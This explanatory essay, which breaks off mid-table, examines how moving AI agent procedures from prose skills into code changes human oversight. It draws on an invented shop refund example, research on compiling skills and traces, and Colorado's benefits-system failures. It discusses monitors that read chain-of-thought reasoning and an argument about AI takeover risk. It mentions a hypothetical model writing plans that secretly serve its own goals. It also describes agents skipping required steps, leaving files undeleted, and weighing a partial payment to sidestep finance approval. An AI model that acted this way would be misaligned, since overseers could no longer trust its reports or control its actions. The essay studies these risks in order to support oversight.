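# What oversight is lost when an AI agent's procedures move from natural language into code

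## The forms an agent's procedure can take

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. Much of this work recurs. For example, a shop's agent handles the same few complaints every day, and a programming agent prepares one software release after another. Developers therefore give agents procedures, which are reusable descriptions of how to do a kind of task. A procedure can be written as instructions in ordinary language or as a program. Developers, and agents themselves, increasingly choose programs, which affects how well people can oversee the agent. A computer follows a program exactly, and a tester can try it before anyone relies on it. But fewer people can read a program, and it may leave out things that were in the instructions it replaced.

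### Agents, tool calls and harnesses

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool (such as a web search or a payment service) and supplies the inputs. A program around the model, called the harness, reads the message, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next message. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, and lists building prompts, calling tools and keeping track of state among the harness's jobs. Some harnesses are little more than a loop and leave every decision to the model. Others fix in advance which steps run, in what order, and when the model is called.

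Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they act. The record of a run includes this reasoning, called the chain of thought, along with the tool calls and their results. A monitor, which can be a person or another model, reads the record and flags suspected misbehaviour.

Coding agents, which can read files and write and run their own programs, came into wide use in early 2025, according to *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026). Such an agent can write procedures as well as follow them.

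### A procedure in prose

Consider an invented online shop whose agent handles complaints. Its refund procedure is three sentences long:

> Refund damaged orders up to $50 if the customer reports the damage within 30 days. If the account looks unusual, or you are unsure, ask a colleague before paying. The $50 limit exists because finance must approve larger sums.

The language model interprets this text again each time a complaint arrives. It has to decide what counts as damage and which accounts are unusual, and only its own reading of the text keeps it to the $50 limit.

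The shop would probably store the three sentences as a skill, a folder that holds a procedure. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025 in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* and published it as an open standard that December. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a header that gives a name and a description of at most 1,024 characters. The instructions follow, in whatever form the author likes. Optional subfolders hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

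The agent loads a skill in stages. At startup the harness shows the model only the names and descriptions of the available skills, about 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a task seems to match a description, the agent loads the whole of SKILL.md, which should stay under 5,000 tokens. It opens further files only when the task requires them. Microsoft's *Agent Skills*, the documentation for that company's implementation, treats running scripts as a separate stage with its own tool call. Microsoft's sample skill, which closely resembles the shop's, handles expense reports. Its folder contains a policy FAQ for the agent to consult and a script called validate.py.

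Scripts differ from the other files in a way that matters for oversight. According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude runs a bundled script, the code never enters the model's context (the text the model has in front of it), only the output, such as "Validation passed".

### What real skill files contain

*From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) collected 18,463 skills from a public registry and 23,199 from individual projects' repositories. The median SKILL.md was 1,678 tokens long in the registry and 1,114 in the projects, so a typical file is far longer than the shop's three sentences. Only 14% of the registry skills and 8% of the project skills had a scripts folder. Some skills may have scripts elsewhere in their folders, but these figures suggest that most skills are still mainly prose.

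The team then read 180 skills closely, ten from each of 18 areas of software engineering, and sorted what they found into six themes.

| Content of the skill file | Share of the 180 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the task and order of steps | 100% | A documentation skill rules out its own use for code comments |
| How to carry out the work | 89% | A code-tracing skill gives the command to run and explains its output |
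| Background knowledge | 85% | A version-control skill explains how one project can have several working folders |
| Rules of conduct | 81% | A monitoring skill forbids tagging data with user IDs |
| Checks on quality and recovery from errors | 69% | A documentation skill supplies a "health check" for finished pages |
| Dealings with users and other agents | 68% | A project-management skill requires confirmation before deleting a branch |

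The finer categories bear more directly on oversight. Explicit constraints and prohibitions appeared in 45% of the files, and recommended practices, often with the reasons for them, appeared in 77%. About 63% told the agent how to deal with its user, often by requiring consent before a consequential step, and 24% covered handing work over to others, including human experts. Real files therefore contain counterparts to both the shop's instruction to ask a colleague and its explanation of the $50 limit. The percentages describe an evenly spread sample rather than skills in general, and Gao and colleagues excluded skills unrelated to software engineering, a group that would include a refund procedure.

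They also examined how people had edited 444 skills. Only 1.6% of the edits people made when adopting a skill from the registry, and 1.2% of the changes to locally written skills, involved rules about dealing with users. Whoever first writes such a rule therefore mostly decides it for everyone who copies the file.

### From instructions to programs

Two surveys of the field use the word "skill" more broadly, for a reusable procedure in any form. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as four parts, S = (C, π, T, R). C is the condition under which the procedure applies, π the policy that selects each action, T the condition for stopping, and R the interface through which an agent or another program calls it. In the shop's case, C is a complaint about a damaged order, T is the point when the customer has either the money or an answer, and R is a name with a list of inputs. The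 policy π can be prose, code, a trained neural network or a mixture. The shop can therefore replace its three sentences with a program without changing C, T or R, and the procedure will look the same from outside.

The forms differ in what interprets them. Only the language model interprets prose instructions. A skill with bundled scripts has two interpreters, since the model reads the prose and decides when to run a script, and the computer executes the script line by line. The shop might leave the judgement about unusual accounts in SKILL.md and move the date arithmetic into a script. Jiang and colleagues see a risk where the two meet, because the agent has to choose which to follow when the prose and the code conflict.

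A generated script is a program that the agent writes and runs to carry out several steps at once. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of an agent copying a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a customer's record in Salesforce. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting agents to outside systems.) With separate tool calls, the transcript passes through the model twice, once when it arrives and again when the model writes it out for Salesforce. With a script, the transcript goes directly from one service to the other, and the model sees only what the script prints or returns. The model writes the script, and the computer interprets it. A script is a procedure in the strict sense only if it will be reused. Agents can save working code as a function for later tasks. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* describes Claude repeatedly writing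 the same script to apply the company's styling, which a stored script makes unnecessary.

A registered tool is a stored program that the agent calls by name. Under the Model Context Protocol, each tool has a name, a schema (a formal list of the inputs it accepts) and usually a description. The model uses these to choose a tool and fill in the inputs. A server, which may belong to another company, then runs the code. The protocol recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call and that applications show the user the inputs beforehand, but neither measure lets anyone see the code.

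Such a program would not always count as a tool under the surveys' definitions. Jiang and colleagues reserve that word for a single operation with no decisions inside it. In *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026) similarly call a plain web search a tool, but call a wrapper that inspects error codes and falls back on an archived copy of the page a skill. The distinction is sound, but it depends on the code behind the name, and the search and the wrapper may look much the same to a model that calls them.

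At the far end of the range, the whole procedure becomes a harness. *SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) presents a compiler that does this to existing skills. A language model first extracts the skill's requirements and arranges them as a graph of typed steps, and fixed rules then turn the graph into a program without using a model again. One example is a public skill for handling health data under American privacy law. The skill requires the agent to check for a signed agreement with an outside company before sending it patient information. An agent working from the prose has to remember the check, whereas the compiled program cannot reach the sending step unless the check has succeeded.

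Compiling a procedure into code does not have to remove the model's judgement. The model still judges whether a text contains patient information, and the harness calls it to do so at a set point in the sequence. When the skill leaves the details of a sub-task open, the harness passes that sub-task to an agent. The computer executes the procedure and calls the model for particular answers, which may still be wrong.

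Some researchers want to move procedures the other way, from code into natural language. Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* that a harness's logic is usually in controller code, where people find it hard to inspect or compare. They instead wrote harness policies as editable documents, had a shared program interpret them with the help of models, and got task results comparable to those of the code versions.

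The two surveys seem to disagree about which forms are easiest to check, mostly because they use "check" in different senses. Jiang and colleagues describe natural-language skills as easy to audit, though ambiguous and beyond the reach of ordinary software testing. Badhe and colleagues give the same skills their lowest rating, none, for what anyone can verify before a run. In their ranking, a structured format such as JSON allows a check of the inputs, executable code allows static analysis (examining a program without running it), and contracts, which state what must hold before and after each step, allow formal proof. A person can read prose and object to it, and a machine can test code, but a form that suits one kind of check may make the other difficult. Badhe and colleagues add that no format verifies the prose instructions or the conditions that trigger a skill. A script can therefore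 be thoroughly tested while the SKILL.md file that determines when it runs has not been.

### The refund rule as code

Suppose the shop now replaces its three sentences with a function, and registers it as a tool:

```python
def refund_damaged_order(order, report):
    if not report.damaged:
        return "refused: no damage"
    if order.total > 50:
        return "refused: over $50"
    if (report.date - order.delivered).days > 30:
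        return "refused: too late"
    return pay(order.customer, order.total)
```

The function is better than the prose in some ways. It counts the 30 days from delivery, which the prose never specified, and a persuasive customer can't get it to pay more than the limit. But it takes `report.damaged` as a yes or no, so a person or a model must already have looked at the photograph of the broken vase and decided whether it counts as damaged. The function also omits the instruction to ask a colleague and the reason for the limit. An agent given that reason might have passed a $60 claim to finance, but the function rejects it.

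Oversight is the ability to detect unwanted behaviour. It has three parts: auditing before use, monitoring during use and investigating afterwards. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, uses the same division. For the shop, auditing means reading or testing the refund procedure before the agent relies on it, monitoring means watching complaints as they are processed, and investigating means working out how a bad payment happened.

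An auditor who can program benefits from the move to code, because two test orders, at $50 and $51, show what happens at the limit. But suppose an account opened yesterday reports six broken vases at $49 each. Under the prose procedure, the agent should ask a colleague. If it pays anyway, a monitor can compare the payments with a written rule, and perhaps read reasoning in which the model considered the account. The function pays all six claims, as written, and adds only six calls and six payments to the record. An investigator who opens the code will find the number 50 but no mention of finance. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), which argues for code as something a harness can run and inspect, acknowledges that human intent is not itself code.

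The shop's programmer could have kept the reason in a comment and sent doubtful accounts to a colleague with one more line of code, but did neither. The function works, and most days nobody will notice the difference. This raises the question of what an overseer could see in the natural-language procedure but cannot see in the code.

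## How instructions and experience become code, and what is dropped

The shop's programmer wrote the refund function from written instructions, and the SIGIL compiler also starts from written instructions. Other systems start from experience. An agent works through a task, and a model turns the record of the run into a program. An overseer of such a program may have no written procedure to compare it with. In both cases, what carries over into the program depends on the person or system that writes it.

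### From a solved task to a stored function

*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called agent skill induction. The agent operates websites through 15 basic actions, such as clicking, typing and scrolling. It receives tasks one at a time and turns some of its successes into functions that it can call later.

Suppose an agent has to count a shop's reviews that contain the word "satisfied". It opens the Marketing menu, then the reviews page, types the word into the search box, clicks Search and reports the answer, 2. It writes out its reasoning before each action. Nobody supplies the right answer, so the same language model, given a different prompt, uses the request, the actions, the final state of the page and the agent's reply to judge whether the run succeeded. Only runs that it accepts proceed to the next step.

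Next the system cleans the record by deleting every step that caused an execution error and using a model to shorten the reasoning at each remaining step to one sentence. This cuts the reasoning by 85%, from an average of 87.9 tokens per step to 13.4, before the model has written any code.

In the cleaning prompt's worked example, an agent must find which customers have placed the most orders. It opens the list of a page's available columns and finds none for the number of orders. It concludes that the information must be elsewhere, or that it will have to work from the orders themselves, and chooses the Sales menu as the most logical place to look. The summary reads "Clicked the SALES link to access the Orders section for customer order histories." This keeps the action and its immediate purpose but omits the failed search and the other possibility. A reader of the summary would not know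 that the Sales menu was a fallback. If the shop later added a column for the number of orders, nothing in the summary would indicate that the detour was no longer needed.

A model then writes functions from the cleaned record. For the reviews task it writes two, one that opens the page of reviews and one that searches it for a given term. The prompt specifies short functions with documentation of their inputs, outputs and examples of use. It forbids try-except blocks, Python's usual way of handling errors. It contains no instruction to document the reasons for the steps or when not to use the function.

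Finally the system tests the functions. The model rewrites the original run so that it calls the new functions in place of the steps they cover. The system cuts off everything after the last such call, because otherwise the run would end by repeating the old answer, 2, whether or not the functions worked. It replays the shortened run on the website and lets the agent finish the task. The functions that the run called join the agent's set of actions if three things are true:

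- the model judge accepts the result;
- the run called at least one new function;
- every call to a new function changed the web page.

A function passes if a model judges that it helped, on one occasion, to solve the task it came from. This test is poorly suited to functions that should sometimes do nothing, because a call that correctly takes no action would leave the page unchanged and fail. That hardly matters for a function that searches reviews, but three of the refund function's four outcomes are refusals. The refund function could pass only on a complaint that ended in payment, so its refusals would go untested.

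### Why developers convert

Wang and colleagues tested the method on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on imitation websites, including a shop, a forum and a map service. They compared it with *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method that stores skills as text. In that method, an agent writes down a routine after each apparent success, describing the page, the reasoning and the action for every step, and keeps these routines in its context as guidance. The results date from 2025, and all the agents in the comparison used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old.

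| Stored skills | Tasks solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 5.6 |
| Text | 36.3% | 5.9 |
| Programs | 40.4% | 5.0 |

Testing seems to account for most of the programs' advantage. The agent with text skills added new ones in 31.4% of turns, with no check to reject bad ones, while programs passed verification in 15.6% of turns. Wang and colleagues separated the effect of testing from that of format on the shopping site. The agent's success rate was 32.6% with untested text skills and 40.1% with tested programs it could call. When skills were tested as programs and then converted back into text, the rate was 39.0%. The main results give untested text skills 34.8% on the same site, but even against that figure, the tested text keeps about four fifths of the gain. An overseer who prefers prose could therefore keep skills as text and still get most of the benefit, at least on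 tasks of this length.

Programs had a clearer lead on longer tasks. In one task, changing a customer's billing and shipping addresses, the agent with programs took 4 steps and the agent with text skills took 27. The agent without stored skills reached its 50-step limit before finishing.

By late 2026 ordinary agents rarely failed simple tasks of this kind, and the argument for conversion had shifted towards cost. In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution of Recurring Tasks* (November 2026), García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues replace the whole agent instead of adding to its actions. Their compiler, itself an agent, reads traces (records of successful runs) and writes a workflow, a graph in which each step has one of three types. An EXECUTE step runs ordinary code. In a DECIDE step, a model chooses from a fixed set of answers or gives a score, and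 in a GENERATE step, a model produces open-ended text or data. A simple program then follows the graph and calls a model only for DECIDE and GENERATE steps.

They tested this on three kinds of request in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps: following music artists who have enough followers, moving an alarm, and removing songs by release date. The workflows handled all 30 new cases correctly, and the original agent handled 29. The median run cost 98 times less and took 0.6 seconds instead of 46, and the average number of model calls fell from 10.1 to 1.0. The new cases had different users and data, but every instruction in them had already appeared in a trace, so the test did not cover new kinds of request.

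Compiling a workflow took three to five minutes. The investment pays off after *C*/(*a* − *r*) runs, where *C* is the combined cost of the traces and the compilation, *a* is the cost of an agent run and *r* is the cost of a workflow run. For alarms, that is $0.063/($0.001573 − $0.000034), or 41 runs. The other two tasks broke even after 31 and 50 runs.

Code also behaves more consistently than an agent following written instructions, which helps overseers as well as developers. *FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026) converted runs of data-analysis tasks into programs with a few model calls. The programs gave correct results and made identical tool calls every time, using about 70 times fewer input tokens than an agent following a text skill. With up to ten requests combined in one prompt, the agent's accuracy fell to about 23%, partly because it seemed to mix up the skills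 for different requests, while the programs still made no errors. Someone who has reviewed one run of such a program has a good idea of what the next will do, which is much less true of the agent.

### What conversion drops

These gains come from removing work that a model used to do, some of which an overseer could see. The table lists five things that can disappear in the shop example. To see one of them, an overseer needs the record of a run. Suppose the agent, while it still followed prose instructions, received a $60 claim and considered paying $50 of it. It passed the claim on because it decided that a partial payment would sidestep finance.

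| What can disappear | With the prose procedure | With the refund function |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Finance must approve sums above $50 | The number 50 |
| Rejected alternatives | The agent's reasoning about part payments | Nothing |
| Exceptions | Ask a colleague if the account looks unusual or you are unsure | Every path ends in payment or refusal |
| Vague words | "Unusual", "unsure" | No check on the account or on anyone's doubts |
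| Fresh readings of the situation | The model reads the complaint before it pays | The code checks a yes or no, a total and two dates |

Reasons matter most when circumstances change. If finance raises its threshold to $100, anyone who reads the prose can see that the refund limit needs another look. Someone who reads only the function can't tell whether 50 comes from a finance rule, the price of a typical vase or a typo. A compiler working from traces may never be given the reason. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) relies mainly on how data passes between tool calls and treats summaries of the agent's reasoning only as auxiliary evidence. For each dependency it infers between calls, the compiler stores the value that passed between them and the other possible sources it ruled out. A reviewer can use this record to check why one step must come before another, but the reason for the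 $50 limit is a matter of policy and would not appear in that data.

Knowing that part payment was rejected helps prevent an easy mistake later. Customers with $60 claims will object to being refused, and a well-meaning programmer might change the function to pay them the first $50. Nothing in the code warns against this. Wang and colleagues cleaned the records for their text skills in the same way, so a prose procedure that a model distils from experience can have the same gap, although the original text format at least reserved a place for the reasoning at each step.

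Compilers discard actions as well as thoughts. El Yadouni and Li's compiler sorts the actions in a trace into categories such as essential, exploratory, redundant and required by policy. In one task, requesting money through a payment app, it reduced 34 observed calls to 11. Much of what a compiler removes is unnecessary, such as looking up how a tool works, but a safety check that finds nothing wrong can look unnecessary too. Suppose the shop's agent looks up the age of an account, sees nothing odd and pays. Because the age appears in no later call, the lookup seems to have served no purpose unless the compiler recognises it as part of a decision or knows that policy requires it. El Yadouni and Li's compiler reduces this risk by keeping any action it cannot classify.

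Similarly, in one of García-Carrasco and colleagues' early trials, every trace ended with a call reporting that the task was complete. One compiled workflow made all the right changes to the user's account but left out that call, so the system never recorded the task as done. The researchers then updated the compiler's written instructions to require the call.

Exceptions are hard to learn from experience because a trace contains only what happened. When García-Carrasco and colleagues gave their compiler a single trace, the resulting workflows handled 4 of 10 new alarm requests and 2 of 10 song requests. The alarm in the trace moved in one direction, and the compiler wrote that direction into the procedure. With three traces, the workflows handled all ten requests in both tasks. But more traces help only if they contain the variation. If every recorded complaint ended in a payment, a compiler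 could not learn from them to ask a colleague. A compiler that starts from instructions can also miss an exception, but an overseer can then check the program against the instructions.

A gap does less harm if the program detects when it has reached one. El Yadouni and Li's payment workflow passed 15 of 21 tests on cases withheld from the compiler. It failed when it needed a branch missing from the traces, and in those cases it escalated the request instead of acting. For another task, the compiler refused to produce a workflow because the traces did not establish how to carry out an irreversible action. The refund function has no such fallback. Even if it had one, the six claims for broken vases at $49 each might not trigger it, because each claim looks ordinary on its own.

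Vague words let a reader consider signs that nobody thought to list. A developer can replace them with a rule, keep a model call for them, or leave them out, as the shop did. Sabouri and colleagues call replacing them with a rule "codifying". In their example, an agent checks rental listings for scams and flags those that ask for money before a viewing. A program could look for the word "send" or "pay", followed by the name of a payment app and then "before". It would give the same answer every time at almost no cost, but it would miss a listing that asked for a deposit by bank transfer.

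In Sabouri and colleagues' experiment, rules replaced all the judgements that models would have made about the data, and the programs made no errors. But the tasks depended on questions such as whether a figure had crossed a threshold. Sabouri and colleagues point out that benchmarks rarely test words such as "suspicious", and they plan to build one that does. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence that rules can handle a word like "unusual". If the shop defined an unusual account as one less than 30 days old, the function would catch the account opened yesterday but not a five-year-old account that someone had stolen.

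"Unsure" is harder still to express in code, because it refers to the reader's doubt. The closest equivalent is probably a DECIDE step that returns a confidence value with its answer. A workflow could then send low-confidence cases down a separate path, perhaps to a colleague. García-Carrasco and colleagues allow for this, but none of their three main workflows chose its next step directly from a model's answer.

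The last item in the table is when a model gets to look at the situation. *Agent Workflow Memory* describes an experiment in which the agent could call its routines as single actions, which caused difficulty in tasks such as booking a flight. When a user types "New York", the website often lists nearby airports. An agent working step by step can see the list and choose from it, but a stored routine enters all the details in a fixed sequence, so the agent can't look at the options before the routine continues.

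How much the shop loses depends on how much of the process it converts to code. If an agent still reads each complaint before calling the function, it may notice a customer's remark that a replacement has already arrived. If the shop connects its complaint form directly to the function, no model reads the remark. Each model call that a workflow removes was a chance to notice something like this, but also a chance to make a mistake. In Sabouri and colleagues' tests, an agent with a correct skill still added up a column of daily visits wrongly.

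Converting a procedure into code can also expose a hidden decision. One benchmark task asked for a comparison of growth in percentages, but the agent compared totals instead. Both methods gave the same answer in that run, so the grader accepted it. The text skill written from the run kept the shortcut, and accuracy on that task fell to 67%, compared with 87% for an agent with no skill. The model that wrote the program had to plan the calculation first, and it corrected the error.

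### When people do the translating

Programmers were turning written policy into code long before language models existed. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes a case where this went badly wrong. In September 2004, Colorado launched a computer system to decide who could receive food stamps, welfare payments and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. State programmers wrote the policies into tables of rules, and a contractor built the software that applied them.

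By April 2007, according to Citron, programmers had put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into the system. The count comes from release notes, which record corrections, so it leaves out wrong rules that nobody had yet found. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that appeared in neither federal nor state law. Another turned away pregnant women because they were not in an "approved facility". The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%.

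Citron's explanations for such errors would also apply to the refund function. Programmers often don't know the policy area, and they prefer questions with yes-or-no answers. For example, federal law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. Citron warns that a programmer might be tempted to encode the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

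The reasons for the rules were also lost. Colorado's system required caseworkers to state whether some applicants were "beggars", though no federal or state policy called for this question. Citron requested the rule tables and any accompanying notes, but received only lists of corrections. The programmers had apparently kept no record of their reasoning, so Citron could not tell whether they or officials had come up with the question.

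Human review did not prevent the errors. Caseworkers approved the system's decisions before they took effect, but Citron cites research showing that people tend to trust a computer's answer and look less hard for evidence against it. The system also kept no record of which facts and rules had led to a decision, so a caseworker who doubted a decision could not trace its cause.

The comparison with agents has limits. Litigation forced Colorado's officials to look for incorrect rules, and they could recognise them because the laws existed in writing. Functions that an agent derives from its own experience may have no written source. Without one, an overseer can still test whether the functions work, but can't check them against a text to see whether they match what somebody wanted.

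In other respects, agents' developers are better placed than Colorado was. Colorado tried its system in a few counties for only twenty days before using it statewide, whereas Wang and colleagues accepted only functions that had worked at least once. Repairs can also be much faster. Colorado took two years to correct the rule about cancer patients, even though a newspaper had reported the problem. García-Carrasco and colleagues' compiler can produce a new workflow in minutes, although it may change more than the error. Three compilations of the same traces for the music-artist task produced workflows of 20, 15 and 19 steps. All three worked, but a reviewer who had approved one would have to review the next from the beginning.

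Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million in 2008 because of errors in processing food stamps, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (Colorado Center on Law and Policy, 2025) reports that the state still used the system in December 2025 and was spending $30 million to $50 million a year on a contractor to maintain it.

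Citron's article recommends automation where consistency matters more than discretion, and advises against it where a policy lets people raise circumstances that software cannot anticipate. By that standard, the shop was right to put the $50 limit and the 30-day deadline into code. The decision about unusual accounts should have stayed with someone who could look at the account, but once the programmer left it out of the function, no one was responsible for it.

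## Whether the written procedure settles what the agent does

An overseer can read in the shop's three sentences what the agent should do about a broken vase, but what it actually does depends on how closely it follows them. If the agent often skips the instruction to ask a colleague, an overseer who relies on that instruction is wrong about how the agent behaves, and moving the procedure into code may reduce oversight less than it seems to.

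### The argument from language agents

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a detailed case for keeping an agent's instructions in prose. They define a language agent as a language model with files of sentences that serve as its beliefs, desires and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town of such agents, each with a written backstory. A program feeds an agent's important memories into a language model, which writes a plan for the next day, and the plan goes into the same file as the memories. One inhabitant, Sam Moore, wakes up intending to run in a local election and spends the day asking neighbours for their votes. Anyone who opened his file that morning could have read the plan before he acted on it.

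The argument has three premises:

- an agent's files hold its goals and plans as sentences in ordinary language;
- those sentences drive what the agent does;
- people can read them.

If all three are true, people can find out what an agent is about to do and stop it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that a less capable AI could do the reading, and that the system could block any plan that failed the check. Partly for this reason, they think language agents greatly reduce the danger of people losing control of artificial general intelligence. They start from an existing estimate that such a loss of control has about a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. In two illustrative calculations, they lower that chance to 1.9% and 0.05%.

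A skill is a plan that somebody wrote in advance, so the argument applies to procedures too. In a weak sense, the sentences in a skill "drive" the agent if changing them changes its behaviour, and they clearly do. *HEXIS* (WorldBuilder013 and Li, 2026) quotes results from SkillsBench, a set of 87 agent tasks, in which well-made skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In a strong sense, the sentences drive the agent only if it does what they say. An overseer who wants to predict behaviour from the text needs the strong sense, but the design of a language agent guarantees only that the model receives the sentences.

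Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider one way an agent's behavior could diverge from its written procedure. A future model might develop goals of its own and write plans that secretly served them. They reply that the model doesn't know its answers control an agent, and that it could pursue a long-term scheme only by storing notes in files that people can read. The point about stored notes still has some force. But the models in today's agents do have the information that their answers control an agent, because they read descriptions of their tools and write the calls themselves. Even without a hidden goal, an agent can depart from its instructions by missing a step.

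### How closely agents follow prose

Adherence is the share of a procedure's applicable requirements that an agent meets during a run. Suppose a customer reports a broken $30 vase 12 days after delivery. The shop's agent checks the damage, the price and the account, but not the date, and issues a refund. The refund is correct, but the agent met only three of four requirements, so its adherence is 75%. Someone who looked only at the outcome would not learn that the agent might also refund a late claim.

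Small lapses add up over a long procedure. WorldBuilder013 and Li write the chance of at least one departure in *K* steps as

*F* = 1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − ε*ₖ*)

where each ε is the chance of departing at that step after following all the earlier ones. If the chance were 5% at every step, an agent would depart from a 20-step procedure somewhere in 64% of runs.

In *Skill-Use*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how well eight models follow real skills. They built 177 tasks around 79 skills and ran each model in two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. The agents had to decide whether to open a skill. In Claude Code, four of the eight models opened the right skill in fewer than half of their runs. Even when agents opened it, the best average score for carrying out the required steps was 63.8%.

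Showing the model the whole skill from the start made agents more likely to use it, but hardly changed how well they followed it. The harness made a larger difference for some models. GPT-5.5 scored 62.5% on required steps in Claude Code and 49.0% in Codex, so knowing the skill and the model isn't enough to predict how closely the agent will follow the text.

These scores probably understate adherence to a whole file, because the team dropped any requirement that a strong model met without seeing the skill. The models tested are also no longer the newest.

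Agents generally respected prohibitions better than they completed required steps, except in security and compliance skills. If the shop's agent follows this pattern, it will keep to the $50 limit more reliably than it will ask a colleague, which is the step that involves a person.

Agents have particular trouble with rules that depend on other rules. *SLBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 86 cases involving such rules, for example an approval that must come before an action or a clean-up that must follow it. One skill for clinical notes requires the agent to delete notes and session files after processing. The agent changed the upload process as the user asked but left two files, note.txt and summary.json, on the disk. An auditor who read the deletion rule in the skill might have assumed that the files were gone.

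Rates of unsafe behaviour in these tests reached 70%. Chen and colleagues chose cases where a mistake would be serious, and some prompts put mild pressure on the agent, such as asking it to "unblock this", so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use. A checklist that spelled out how the rules depended on each other cut violations by 63% on the cases it targeted, which shows that prose instructions can be made more effective without turning them into a program.

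Agents depart from written procedures partly because they have other habits. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a programming agent, using four models and eight variations of its plan. Without an explicit plan, the agents fell back on habits from training, which were often incomplete or inconsistently applied. Periodic reminders of the plan reduced violations. An overseer can't learn about these competing habits by reading the plan, because no file describes them.

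The same problem affects plans that agents write for themselves, which are closer to what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had in mind. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) introduces the term "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap" for a mismatch between the plan an agent announces and what it then does. An agent can reach the right result without following its announced plan, so success at the task doesn't rule out such a gap.

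### How SIGIL builds a procedure into a program

SIGIL, the compiler that turns skills into harnesses, is designed to make an agent's behaviour match the written procedure. Dantanarayana and colleagues divide its work into four stages.

A language model first reads the skill and lists its requirements. For each one, it records the source passage, the conditions for applying it, and whether the skill requires, permits or forbids the behaviour. The compiler then has a model check the list against the skill for omissions. If the model finds any, the compiler extracts those parts again.

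Next, a model arranges the requirements as a graph, using 13 kinds of instruction. Four have a model choose from fixed options (SELECT), extract information, revise a value or write new content. A fifth, DELEGATE, gives an agent a limited sub-task. Others run local code (COMPUTE), look something up (OBSERVE) or change something in the outside world (ACT). The rest control the order of steps and end the procedure. The graph is typed, so every value passed between steps has a declared data type, such as a date or a yes or no.

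The compiler then checks that each requirement has a place in the graph, that every step has its inputs on every path that leads to it, and that the necessary tools exist. It repairs mechanical faults itself and returns questions of interpretation to the model. If errors remain after a set number of attempts, compilation fails. Finally, fixed rules translate the graph into Jac, a programming language with built-in support for model calls.

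The health-data skill, with its check for a signed agreement, shows what the result guarantees. When the data contains patient information, the compiled path looks roughly like this:

```
SELECT   Does the input contain patient information?
         Options: yes, no
         (if yes)
OBSERVE  Look up the company's agreement
BRANCH   Valid agreement -> ACT: send the data
         Anything else   -> RETURN: blocked
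```

This sending step has only one way in, through a valid agreement. A customer's urgency or a long conversation can't create another.

A compiler can verify such a claim without running anything. WorldBuilder013 and Li, whose own compiler turns skills into state machines, remove the steps that perform the check and test whether any step that must come after it can still be reached from the start. No run can skip the check if *Q*₂ ∩ Reach(*M* − *Q*₁) = ∅, where *M* is the whole machine, *Q*₁ the steps that perform the check, *Q*₂ the steps that must come after it, and Reach the set of steps that a run can still get to. Adherence to a prose rule, by contrast, has to be estimated from samples of runs.

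The guarantee covers the order of steps but not the model's answers. If the model decides that a doctor's note contains no patient information, the run never enters the protected path. The skill's ban on putting patient information in logs has the same weakness, because the program can keep out only the patient information that the model has identified.

### What the SIGIL experiment found

Dantanarayana and colleagues tested the compiler on 11 public skills for work where following the procedure is part of doing the job correctly, such as privacy compliance, security audits and clinical reports. They wrote three tasks for each skill, 33 in all, and ran each task three times in every configuration. Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.2, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B carried out the tasks, and three models served as compilers.

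The team had GPT-5 draft a list of each skill's requirements, separately from the compiler's list, and experts in the field corrected it. GPT-5 then judged whether each run met each requirement.

Agents working from the prose files met between 26.2% and 54.0% of the requirements on average, depending on the model. With harnesses compiled by Claude Opus 5, all four models reached 100%. With harnesses from the other two compilers, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6-Sol, they reached between 96.4% and 100%. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the lowest score with prose, often stopped before finishing the procedure. Under the harness it completed the missing steps and used 2.13 times as many tokens. The other three models used 21% to 45% fewer tokens than with prose, not counting compilation.

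A single mistake can lower a run's prose score by many points, so the scores don't mean that the models got half of everything they attempted wrong. If an agent does two required things in the wrong order, the scoring can fail both, and a run that stops early fails every requirement it didn't reach. This is reasonable for an overseer, since a check done after the data has gone out doesn't protect anyone.

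The scores for compiled harnesses also need some care. GPT-5 saw the program's structure as well as the record of the run, so it could tell which runs came from a compiled harness, and that may have influenced it. In addition, the compilers did not build every requirement into the program. The team used GPT-5 again to sort the mandatory requirements by what had become of them:

| Compiler model | Built into the program's structure | Left as instructions to a model | Missing |
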